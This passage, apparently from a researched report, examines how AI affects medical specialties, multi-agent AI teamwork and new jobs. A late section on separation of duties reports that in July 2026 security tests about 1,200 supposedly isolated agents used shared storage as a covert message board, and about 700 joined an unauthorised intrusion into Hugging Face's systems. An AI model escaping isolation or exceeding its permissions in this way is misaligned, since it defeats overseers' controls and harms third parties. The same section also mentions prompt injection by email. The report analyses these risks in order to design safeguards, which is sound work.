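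The patients were also easier for a generalist than usual in one respect. Another doctor had suspected something and referred them, so they had already had many of the tests. A general cardiologist in a small town has to pick out such a patient from hundreds of people with chest pain. Nobody in the trial examined or questioned a patient. AMIE read only written reports of the scans, although the cardiologists could open the images.

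An earlier study, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), had a weaker design. General cardiologists assessed 204 patients on their own, then revised their answers two months later after seeing AMIE's. A second look might improve an assessment even without AI. The newer trial avoids this problem by using different doctors for the assisted and unassisted assessments.

### Clinical officers in Nairobi

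Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried a tool called AI Consult with real patients. Its clinics rely on clinical officers, who train for three years instead of qualifying as doctors and see every kind of illness. The tool checks their notes as they type, but the officers still make every decision. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may ignore, and red for a serious concern that the officer must read before continuing.

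Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool uses, ran an initial study in which half of the clinical officers had access to the tool. The study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors graded the notes from a sample of 5,666. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

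In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured whether patients got better when clinical officers used an AI tool. They randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

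The tool may have helped slightly despite the higher raw figure, because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least over two weeks and in clinics that already audited their care closely.

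The notes did improve. Officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, and their consultations still took about 11 minutes. Better notes don't necessarily mean better care, since people will write fuller notes when a tool comments on them. But recovery over two weeks may also be too crude a measure to detect better decisions, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

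Clinicians often did not use good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the officers' response to the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which O'Sullivan and colleagues describe, shows the same difficulty more clearly. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on six written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A doctor who overrules a better adviser makes the result worse. However, someone had already collected and selected the facts for these cases, which is a large part of a generalist's work.

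Newer systems may widen the gap. In a June 2026 *Nature* paper, as summarised by Omnicuris, the AI system AMIE managed disease over a series of simulated visits at least as well as primary care doctors. If such results hold with real patients, generalists will need to learn when to defer to AI as well as when to correct it.

### When referrals would fall

AI can also increase referrals to specialists. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer at Penda who heard an unusual sound in a baby's chest. She says she would normally have missed the problem and sent the baby home, but with AI Consult's help she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

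The effect on the total depends on how many referrals were unnecessary to begin with. Imagine two clinics that each see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 need a specialist. In both, AI halves the number of missed patients and the number of unnecessary referrals:

| | Needed referrals made | Unnecessary referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious clinic without AI | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Cautious clinic with AI | 40 | 35 | 75 |
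| Stretched clinic without AI | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Stretched clinic with AI | 40 | 5 | 45 |

These invented figures assume that patients who need a specialist still see one. For referrals to fall further, generalists would have to treat some of those patients themselves. The Stanford results make this plausible for treatment plans, but testing it would require a trial that compares such patients treated by generalists with those treated by specialists, and follows both groups long enough to count deaths and complications.

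Insurers would also have to pay generalists for the extra hour a complicated patient takes, since such a patient is hard to treat in an 11-minute appointment. Courts would need to accept that it was reasonable for the generalist to keep the patient rather than refer them to a specialist. If the law treats AI as no more than a reference book, a cautious doctor will refer anyway, and may do so more often once the software has added a rare disease to the patient's notes. O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that AMIE's detailed suggestions could also lead to unnecessary tests.

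Some referrals would remain because the specialist can do something the generalist can't. For example, a general cardiologist advised by AMIE still isn't qualified to perform heart surgery. Specialists might then see fewer patients for an opinion and spend a larger share of their appointments on procedures, so the specialty would survive with a narrower role.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

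The trials at Stanford and Penda kept a clinician in charge. In January 2026, Utah made an agreement with the company Doctronic that could eventually let AI renew prescriptions by itself. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed, and may not handle controlled drugs or change a treatment.

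The pilot has three phases. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that doctors were to review the output for the first 250 patients and that the system automatically passes certain cases to a person. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

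Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing the cases. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a doctor would not have renewed in the same way. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review.

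An AI that disagrees with a doctor isn't always wrong. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board, state officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that most disagreements carried little risk. Agreement between reviewers is a useful standard for judging the AI, but it can't detect a mistake that doctors and the AI both make, such as renewing a drug the patient no longer needs.

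The dispute that followed was a fight over jurisdiction. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch and that the state was monitoring a limited trial. By July the board wanted the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

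It is unclear whether the board can stop AI from refilling prescriptions. State and federal law don't ordinarily let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In Abbott's terms, doctors' legal claim to this work gave way before AI had replaced them in the workplace. The order is reversed when nurses gradually take on doctors' tasks.

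In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which could ultimately provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will assess the programme (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

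These pilots concern routine care at the boundaries between professions. Family doctors and dermatologists normally treat acne, while obstetricians and physical therapists normally manage recovery after birth. If AI treats ordinary cases directly, those boundaries may matter less to most patients, while each profession keeps the difficult cases. So far, though, the published results describe doctors checking the AI's work. Results from after that check ends will provide better evidence about the division of labour, once officials publish them.

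### Whether doctors lose skills

A doctor who supervises AI needs to remain good at the task. Evidence from colonoscopy made the possible loss of this skill an urgent worry. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths, looking especially for adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, assuming the patients in the two periods were similar.

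Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and the doctors used AI on only some patients in the second, so those they examined without it might have had fewer adenomas than patients in the first period. Seasonal variation or other changes at the centres could also explain part of the fall in detection. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

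*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

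| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI, working without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill and no lasting gain. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had access to it. Their rates look higher than the experts' because the two groups saw different patients, so the rows can't be used to compare the groups' performance.

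The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. After experienced doctors in Norway had used AI, their odds of finding a growth without it were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were between 11% and 47% lower. A modest loss of skill would fit both ranges. The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses. Its phases always came in the same order, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

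People who learn with AI from the start may be affected differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. At Penda, the share of visits that initially produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the first study, which suggests that officers were learning from the tool, or at least learning how to write notes that avoided alerts.

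The evidence doesn't justify assuming that AI will erode specialists' skills, but hospitals could cheaply guard against that loss by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking the results. Patients and insurers accept specialists' claim to a task partly because they expect specialists to do it better than others, so if the Polish result proves right, the loss of skill would also weaken specialists' jurisdiction.

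### New subspecialties

New technology has created medical specialties as well as threatened existing ones. Clinical informatics is the closest precedent for AI. Doctors in this field choose, test and manage the information systems that other doctors use, including software that suggests diagnoses or warns about drugs. The American Board of Medical Specialties recognised it as a subspecialty in 2011, and the first candidates sat the examination in 2013.

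People had been doing clinical informatics for decades before there was a certificate in it, and for some years experienced practitioners could qualify without the fellowship that newcomers take. Doctors from any specialty can join, and a radiologist who does so remains a radiologist, so the new specialty cuts across the old ones instead of replacing them. Clinical informatics meets the definition of a specialty used here for those who spend most of their time on it, but less clearly for doctors who hold the certificate and mainly see patients.

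Hospitals that use AI need someone to test it on their own patients, set its alarm threshold and notice when its performance slips. Penda's staff made hundreds of such decisions. For instance, they changed when the tool ran because they found that its advice was too late to be useful once the officer had explained the treatment to the patient. This work takes skill, but much of it already falls within clinical informatics, so a separate subspecialty in AI is less necessary.

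Existing medical specialties are adding AI to their training. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, for example, recently published a curriculum for using AI safely, according to Pedersen and colleagues. The American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine offers certificates, but it isn't one of the 24 member boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties, so its certificate gives a doctor no recognised claim to particular cases.

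Utah's officials have suggested licensing the AI itself. In their slides to the medical board, a system would go through training that the FDA evaluates, then a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and afterwards come under the agency that disciplines doctors. The state is only considering this, alongside other models such as keeping AI under a doctor's supervision. If a licence covered only certain medical conditions, regulators would be creating specialties for machines, and might define them quite differently from those for people.

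### Image-based, procedural and general fields

Image-based specialties such as radiology and pathology will probably keep their own training and certification through the next decade, while each specialist reads fewer images. Better AI saves little time as long as a person must look at every image, but a rule that lets AI clear normal images without human review could remove a large share of the work in a year or two. Other doctors may also take over some of the reading. Cardiologists already interpret ultrasound images of the heart, and an emergency doctor with a reliable AI tool would have less reason to wait for a radiologist to read a wrist X-ray.

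In procedural fields such as surgery and colonoscopy, AI has so far helped more with seeing than with doing. The person holding the instrument still needs hundreds of repetitions, much like Smith's nail-makers, and hospitals still decide who may hold it. The divisions between these fields should therefore persist longest. Within a field, AI may narrow the gap between beginners and experts, as it did for a time in Norway, and hospitals might then let nurses or less experienced doctors do more of the simple procedures. (Some British hospitals already employ nurses to perform colonoscopies.)

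The boundaries of general fields are the most likely to blur, because generalists are paid for breadth, which AI supplies cheaply. Software may take over prescription renewals and simple complaints, while support like AMIE's lets generalists keep patients they would once have referred. The remaining work would be harder on average, and an 11-minute appointment would not be long enough for it. Generalists would also lose the income from the easy cases, so whether their job becomes wider or just smaller depends on whether insurers pay for longer appointments.

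## Whether AI agents work better as specialists

Doctors specialise partly because nobody can master every field of medicine in one career. But one AI model can hold a good deal of knowledge about cardiology, contract law and accounting, and every copy of it has the same knowledge. A hospital or company could therefore give its work to identical generalist agents, even if the people who supervise them remain specialists.

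### What could still divide the work

Adam Smith's nail-makers became fast by making nails all day. An AI agent usually doesn't get better at drafting contracts by drafting more of them, unless someone saves notes for it or trains its model further, in which case every copy can benefit. A company can also quickly turn a legal agent into a finance agent by giving it different instructions.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model combined with a "harness", the software that selects the model's input, runs its tools and stores its notes. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses or permissions may therefore be able to do different things.

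The harness matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 1 million tokens, or pieces of words. Beyond that, the software has to summarise earlier work, and the summary may omit something the agent needs later. Two agents could each handle half of a large job, leaving each with less text to take in. A second agent can also check the first one's work without having seen the reasoning behind it, though copies of one model may miss the same errors. And a company may not want to give access to its bank account to an agent that reads strangers' emails, in case an email contains instructions meant to trick the agent.

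These reasons for specialising don't necessarily favour dividing agents by department, such as into legal agents and finance agents. Limited context favours splitting a job into parts, such as the chapters of a report, while independent checking favours splitting it into stages. Permissions depend on how much damage an agent could do. Access to data is the most likely to follow departments, because many companies already store their data by department.

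### Adding agents or letting one work longer

Early results for teams of agents were discouraging. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), cited by Imas and colleagues, found failure rates of 41% to 87%. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost context in hand-offs and didn't check the work properly. Those rates alone don't show that dividing the work was a mistake, because a single agent might have failed at the same tasks just as often.

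*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how adding agents affects performance. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, more agents lowered performance by 39% to 70%. Agents working without coordination also amplified early errors up to 17.2 times. On other kinds of task, adding agents produced large gains.

Agents can lose more information when they work in sequence than when they work in parallel. In a hypothetical case where each hand-off preserves 95% of what the next agent needs to know, ten hand-offs in a row preserve only about 60%. If ten agents instead work in parallel and each reports once to a collector, each report loses only 5%.

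*Swarm Scaling* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares adding agents with letting one agent reason for longer. Imas and colleagues cite it for the estimate that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of longer reasoning. But Ord has pointed out that the usual measurements stop before an agent reaches its context limit. He guesses that the return to longer reasoning falls after that point, which would make adding agents more attractive.

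An experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is consistent with his guess. Agents had to classify the points in a network. When one agent worked for twelve hours instead of six, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Two agents that shared notes and worked for six hours each used the same total time and scored about five points more. The experiment covered only one task and used a fairly small model, so it doesn't establish whether the strongest models would show the same pattern.

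The strongest models may also have had little useful practice at teamwork. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents trained together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing the labour. Noam Brown, one of those researchers, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Today's agents therefore seem well short of the threshold in Imas and colleagues' model beyond which larger AI firms always become more productive.

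### Teams without roles

Wang and colleagues' main experiment shows that agents can gain from working together without specialising. It covered twelve tasks, including formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. In each task, a program could score every attempt, and only the best result counted. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Teammates posted their attempts and scores on a shared forum, but had no roles, manager or assigned work.

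With 100 agents to use, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is

expected best = μ + a × σ

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and a grows slowly with N, from about 1.54 for ten attempts to 2.51 for 100. On the network task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with one of 8.5. The formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 92.1 for the best of ten teams. Teams make fewer attempts, but each attempt is so much better that they still win. One giant team makes only a single attempt, and its members tend to copy one another until they all pursue the same solution.

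On the network task, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on average, compared with 79.0 for a team of ten that worked for the same time. The teams' advantage must therefore have come from sharing results rather than from extra computing.

Wang and colleagues also tried putting one agent in charge of assigning the work. On all three tasks they report, these managed teams did worse than teams without a manager and worse than agents working alone. But workers in the managed teams couldn't communicate with one another, so the teams may have done worse because they lacked the forum rather than because they divided the work. A fairer test would add a manager and keep the forum.

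Dividing work among agents can help when the parts are independent. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes a problem in which agents had to plan the movements of robots on two floors of a building without collisions. Robots on different floors could never collide, so each agent in a team saw only its own floor. Teams met the targets for both floors in 19 runs, while a single agent that saw both floors did so in nine of its 20 runs. Teams finished in about 11 minutes on average and the single agent in 19, although a team's agents would have needed 27 minutes if they had worked one after another. Each agent in a team had less information to handle, but the agents did not have different professions.

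### Subagents for stronger coding models

Software is a harder test, because the parts of a program depend on one another. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs from a specification. One agent either worked alone or could give parts of the job to other agents, called subagents. On 30 randomly chosen tasks from a benchmark called ProgramBench, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points across three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models, but roughly tripled the cost.

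When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated parts of the work to subagents running the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the programs' test pass rate was about two points lower than when one agent worked alone, and the programs cost more. Using Luna saved too little to cover the cost of delegating, so it did not bring the saving a firm hopes for when it passes easy work to junior staff.

Subagents were more useful on hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested whether this was because subagents do more checking. On ProgramBench, an agent can run a finished copy of the program it has to rebuild and compare the results. The researchers added an instruction telling a single agent to explore that copy thoroughly before writing anything. On 16 hard tasks, the average results were:

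| Model | Tests passed by one agent | Change with subagents | Change with the instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

For the oldest model, better instructions produced most of the improvement that subagents did. It is too early to say whether subagents become more or less useful with newer models. Lyu and colleagues plausibly conclude that they become less useful as single agents learn to check their own work. On the ten hard tasks in their random sample, however, the median gain from subagents rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points over the same three generations. That rise is also uncertain, because two runs of the same arrangement differed by about seven points on average with GPT-5.6 Sol.

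Some of the gain in long jobs came from restarting with a clear context. In one case, an agent that continued its old session spent an hour on the only unfinished item in its notes, then made almost no progress for hours. A new session with the same code but no conversation history looked more widely and soon found other faults to fix. The new session was no more specialised than the old one, so a company could get this benefit by restarting its agents regularly.

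Lyu and colleagues also found a familiar problem, that dividing work can leave a necessary task unassigned. They compared a single agent with a team of agents at building an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The team's main agent wrote the core and assigned each of nine libraries to a subagent. The single agent's program passed 76 tests that the team's program failed. No agent on the team had been assigned to connect the core to two of the libraries, and 69 of those tests depended on that connection.

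### A market that favoured specialists

The best evidence for specialised agents comes from Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*. Their agents all use the same model, but have different instructions. At each step of a task, the agents that judge themselves relevant enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so

profit from a step = reward + next agent's bid − own bid

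An agent might pay 3 for its turn, find a useful document and sell it to the next agent for 5, making a profit of 2. Agents also pay rent. The system removes those that go bankrupt and makes slightly altered copies of the richest.

A group of agents answered questions about company accounts, with each agent using one of four tools, such as a search of official filings. After 30 practice questions, the group answered 60% of the 20 test questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools, a difference of three answers. In a mathematics test, the group's best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for the single agent, but the group's average run scored 43.9%.

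Qi and colleagues then added an agent with all four tools to the accounts market. This generalist multiplied briefly but soon shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in searching filings and the web grew to between five and eight agents. According to the researchers, the generalist had to spread its "prompt budget" over too many responsibilities, so its instructions became cautious and vague while the specialists' became precise.

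Limited room for instructions probably doesn't explain the specialists' advantage. The generalist's final instructions run to fewer than 200 words, far fewer than current models can read, so they could have included the specialists' rules as well. Qi and colleagues didn't test longer instructions. The auction may also have favoured specialists because it assigned work one step at a time. The generalist could make only one tool call per turn, so having four tools gave it little advantage over an agent with the right one. A fairer test would give the generalist all the specialists' instructions and let it handle each question from start to finish.

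### Whether roles or repetition produced the gain

In another of Qi and colleagues' experiments, a panel of six roles worked on a program that sends data between cloud computing centres as cheaply as possible. One agent read the code, others planned changes, made them, tested the build and measured the result, and the last submitted the program. The original program cost about $1,035 to run. The researchers compared several ways to improve it:

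| Method | Best cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent attempts, repeated without changing the agents | $999 | 3% |
| Single coding system that revised its program up to 300 times | $930 | 10% |
| Panel of roles whose instructions evolved over 30 rounds | $657 | 37% |

Roles and repeated attempts achieved little by themselves. The evolving panel gained much more, probably because its agents learned to run less resource-intensive checks first and because each round started from the last working program. The comparison can't show how much a single agent would have gained from evolving its instructions in the same way.

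Roles also became less necessary for some of the scientific questions the group worked on. An early success took ten turns, with separate agents supplying background, planning, calculating and checking. Over time, the calculating agent's instructions came to include checks, and a later question needed only a planner, a calculator and a writer. The background and checking agents were still available but didn't bid. Some late questions still took ten turns, so the checking agent still had some work.

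### What departments would still be for

A company passes a customer's contract from sales to tax to legal because each department knows things the others don't. If agents remain generalists, it has less reason to do this, since one agent could draft the wording, work out the price and look up the tax rules. The company might then divide agents' work by customer, as Cabot Bank did with its exceptions clerks, and avoid many of the hand-offs between departments.

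The people checking that work would still differ in what they know, so a legal department could last as a group of checkers even after the agents it supervises are no longer legal specialists. The Lua experiment also suggests that if each agent handles one customer, managers would need to take responsibility for matters that affect all customers, such as keeping discounts consistent.

Separation of duties would remain too, because it never depended on people knowing different things. But having one copy of an agent enter a payment and another approve it is not enough if the copies can communicate freely. Imas and colleagues recount that during security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts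 AI models.

The check also has to cover cases that the first agent didn't choose. In one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an agent added a rule that made its program reject almost any input with an import line. It then ran 27 checks, but missed the fault because it tested only one-line programs. For payments, a company would need separate accounts and passwords for the two agents, records that neither can alter, and a checker that picks its own sample. For large sums, it would probably also want a person with the authority to refuse the payment.

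## New roles, and how people learn to fill them

A company whose agents draft and price contracts still needs people to direct the agents, catch their mistakes and take responsibility for the result. These tasks could become new occupations or extra duties in existing ones. New technology has often brought new kinds of work, and the US census has recorded the resulting job titles for more than eighty years.

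### New job titles since 1940

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each answer to an index of about 35,000 titles. When clerks repeatedly see a title that fits none of these, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010, although people had done all three jobs before the titles were added.

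In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of occupations and discarded titles that only reworded an older one. They estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the index after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

These figures are approximate because the census doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and it employs a million people, the researchers count 400,000 of them as doing new work, even if most people still hold the old titles. A new title is also weaker evidence of new work than a new specialty with its own training. For example, "Amusement park worker" entered the index in 2000. And because the Census Bureau rarely removes obsolete titles, the index can't be used to measure how many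 new kinds of work have disappeared.

Between 1940 and 1980, many new job titles were in middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, they have appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. People without a degree have found new kinds of work mostly in personal and health services.

To find out why, Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent for strengthening fingernails as augmenting nail technicians because it resembles the service they provide, and a patent for a mail-sorting machine as automating mail handlers' work because it resembles the tasks they do. Occupations with more augmenting patents gained more new job titles, but those with more automating patents did not. Demand mattered too, since competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it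 affected.

An agent that drafts contracts automates a lawyer's task, but it might also let a law firm offer something new, such as a yearly review of every contract a client has signed. If the past is a guide, new specialties are more likely to come from new services like this than from supervising the agent that drafts the contracts.

### Counting the new roles

The census is too slow to show how AI agents have changed job titles, so the current evidence comes mostly from job ads. Organisations may create new roles to direct agents, check their output, supply them with company knowledge, adapt them to a client's work, and take responsibility for the results.

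Among the new roles, job-ad counts are clearest for forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's business to get AI running there. Customers often struggle to connect a powerful model to their own data and systems. The software company Palantir pioneered the role. Ads for it on the job site Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026, according to Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer* (2026). Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, gives the median advertised pay as more than $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for traditional software engineers. The occupation is still small, however, and some of the growth may be a new name for engineers who already installed software for customers.

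Agents also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Developers at Goldman Sachs have run into "tribal knowledge and unwritten rules" when working with agents, according to eFinancialCareers. There is no good count of people whose job is to supply such knowledge. The World Economic Forum (2026) puts the number of new roles such as AI engineers, forward-deployed engineers and data annotators at 1.3 million. That total combines these roles, and annotators, who label examples for AI to learn from, may know nothing about the company that uses the model.

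The closest evidence on the work of directing and checking agents is how often employers put AI in job titles. Indeed Hiring Lab counts the kinds of job for which at least five ads in a quarter have AI in the title. In the United States, it counted 264 in early 2022, 159 a year later and 822 in early 2026. Those 822 were about one in twelve of all kinds of job, and 63% of them were outside technology.

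Some of these ads describe new work, such as reviewing training data or teaching colleagues to use AI. Many others describe old jobs, including "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and a real estate agent whose employer supplies an AI system for finding customers. Five ads are enough for a kind of job to count, so the figures show how widely the label has spread rather than how many people do the work.

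The growing share of freelance ads for software testing, covered earlier, hints at demand for people to check work. Job ads reveal even less about the demand for people to answer for results, because that responsibility is usually part of an existing job. For example, an accountant who signs an audit drafted by AI keeps the same job title.

### The prompt engineer

Interest in one new role, the prompt engineer, has already risen and fallen. Prompt engineers worded instructions so that a language model would give useful answers, and some employers offered as much as $375,000 a year, according to Salesforce Ben. Searches for the role on Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell to between 20 and 30, People Matters reports.

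Those figures count searches by people who wanted the job, which employers seldom offered under that name. The collapse was therefore mostly in people's expectation that it would become an occupation. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told TechSpot that she did not see the job as a standalone title, and that companies usually included the work in jobs such as machine learning engineer.

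Specialist skill in writing prompts became less useful as models improved. TechRepublic's *Forget Prompt Engineering* explains that models can now reply with questions to clarify what the user meant. USC's *Taming the Genie* compares prompt engineers to the internet researchers of the 1990s, whose knowledge of search commands was useful until search engines improved and everyone else learned to search. People still write prompts for a living, and Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Fields (2026) that many of them work as AI agent engineers, data scientists or data analysts.

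Prompt engineering failed three tests of whether a role will last. Much of the expertise was about quirks of models that companies soon replaced. No recognised training led to the job, so nothing kept other people from doing it. Models also took over part of the work. The table applies the same tests to the five needs, and its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Need | Lasting expertise | Training path | Resistance to automation |
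|---|---|---|---|
| Directing agents | Mostly knowledge of the work itself | Existing occupations | Low for routine work, since agents can direct other agents |
| Checking output | Yes, where mistakes are hard to see | Existing occupations | Medium, and lower where a program can test the result |
| Supplying company knowledge | Yes, but useful at only one company | Time at the company | Medium, until someone writes the knowledge down |
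| Fitting agents to a client's work | Yes, both technical and commercial | Software engineering, then practice with clients | Low for the code, higher for finding out what the client needs |
| Answering for results | Yes, where the law requires a licence | Professional training | High while courts and regulators want a person |

Forward-deployed engineers do better on these tests than prompt engineers did, because they need to program, understand a business and deal with its staff. Their high pay is weaker evidence that the role will last. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026) describes a later study by Autor and colleagues, which found that people in new kinds of work earn more while their expertise is scarce, and that this advantage shrinks as others gain the same expertise but lasts longer when the new work is linked to technology.

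Demand for the role also depends on how many companies are adopting agents for the first time. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt agents each year for ten years, and each needs an engineer for six months in its first year and for a twentieth of the time in later years. They would employ 500 engineers in the first year and 950 in the tenth. In the eleventh, with no new adopters, they would need only 500. Frequent changes in the technology would reduce that fall, since companies would have to refit their agents.

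### Whether supervising agents becomes an occupation

Agent supervision makes sense as a separate occupation if it takes much the same knowledge everywhere. Some of the work does, such as setting agents' permissions, keeping records of what they did and shutting them down when they misbehave. The same person can do this for both the finance and marketing departments. Large organisations will probably employ specialists for it, much as hospitals employ doctors trained in clinical informatics.

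But judging an agent's work takes knowledge of the field, so it is easier to have a tax specialist supervise a tax agent than to give the job to a general supervisor. Companies seem to be doing something similar. In Alibaba's experiment, workers who already answered customers' chats supervised the customer service agent. *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'* (Hale, 2026) reports that new recruits at the bank will supervise AI from the moment they start. Fields cites a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey, published in April 2026, in which 60% of employers said they gave interns AI-related tasks.

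Supervising agents will probably become part of most office jobs, and a full-time job for far fewer people. That makes the old specialties more useful, but it also means each one has to keep producing people who know the work well enough to supervise it. Until now, people have learned the work largely by doing the junior tasks that agents are taking over.

### Fewer people starting out

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) studies whether companies that adopt generative AI employ fewer juniors. It uses the online résumés of 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up 3.7% of the sample but had about 16% of its jobs.

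Until the end of 2022, the number of juniors at adopting firms moved in parallel with the number at other firms. Within six quarters, it had fallen by about 9% relative to the others, while senior employment kept rising on its earlier trend. The drop in juniors came from reduced hiring, since they did not leave at a faster rate than before.

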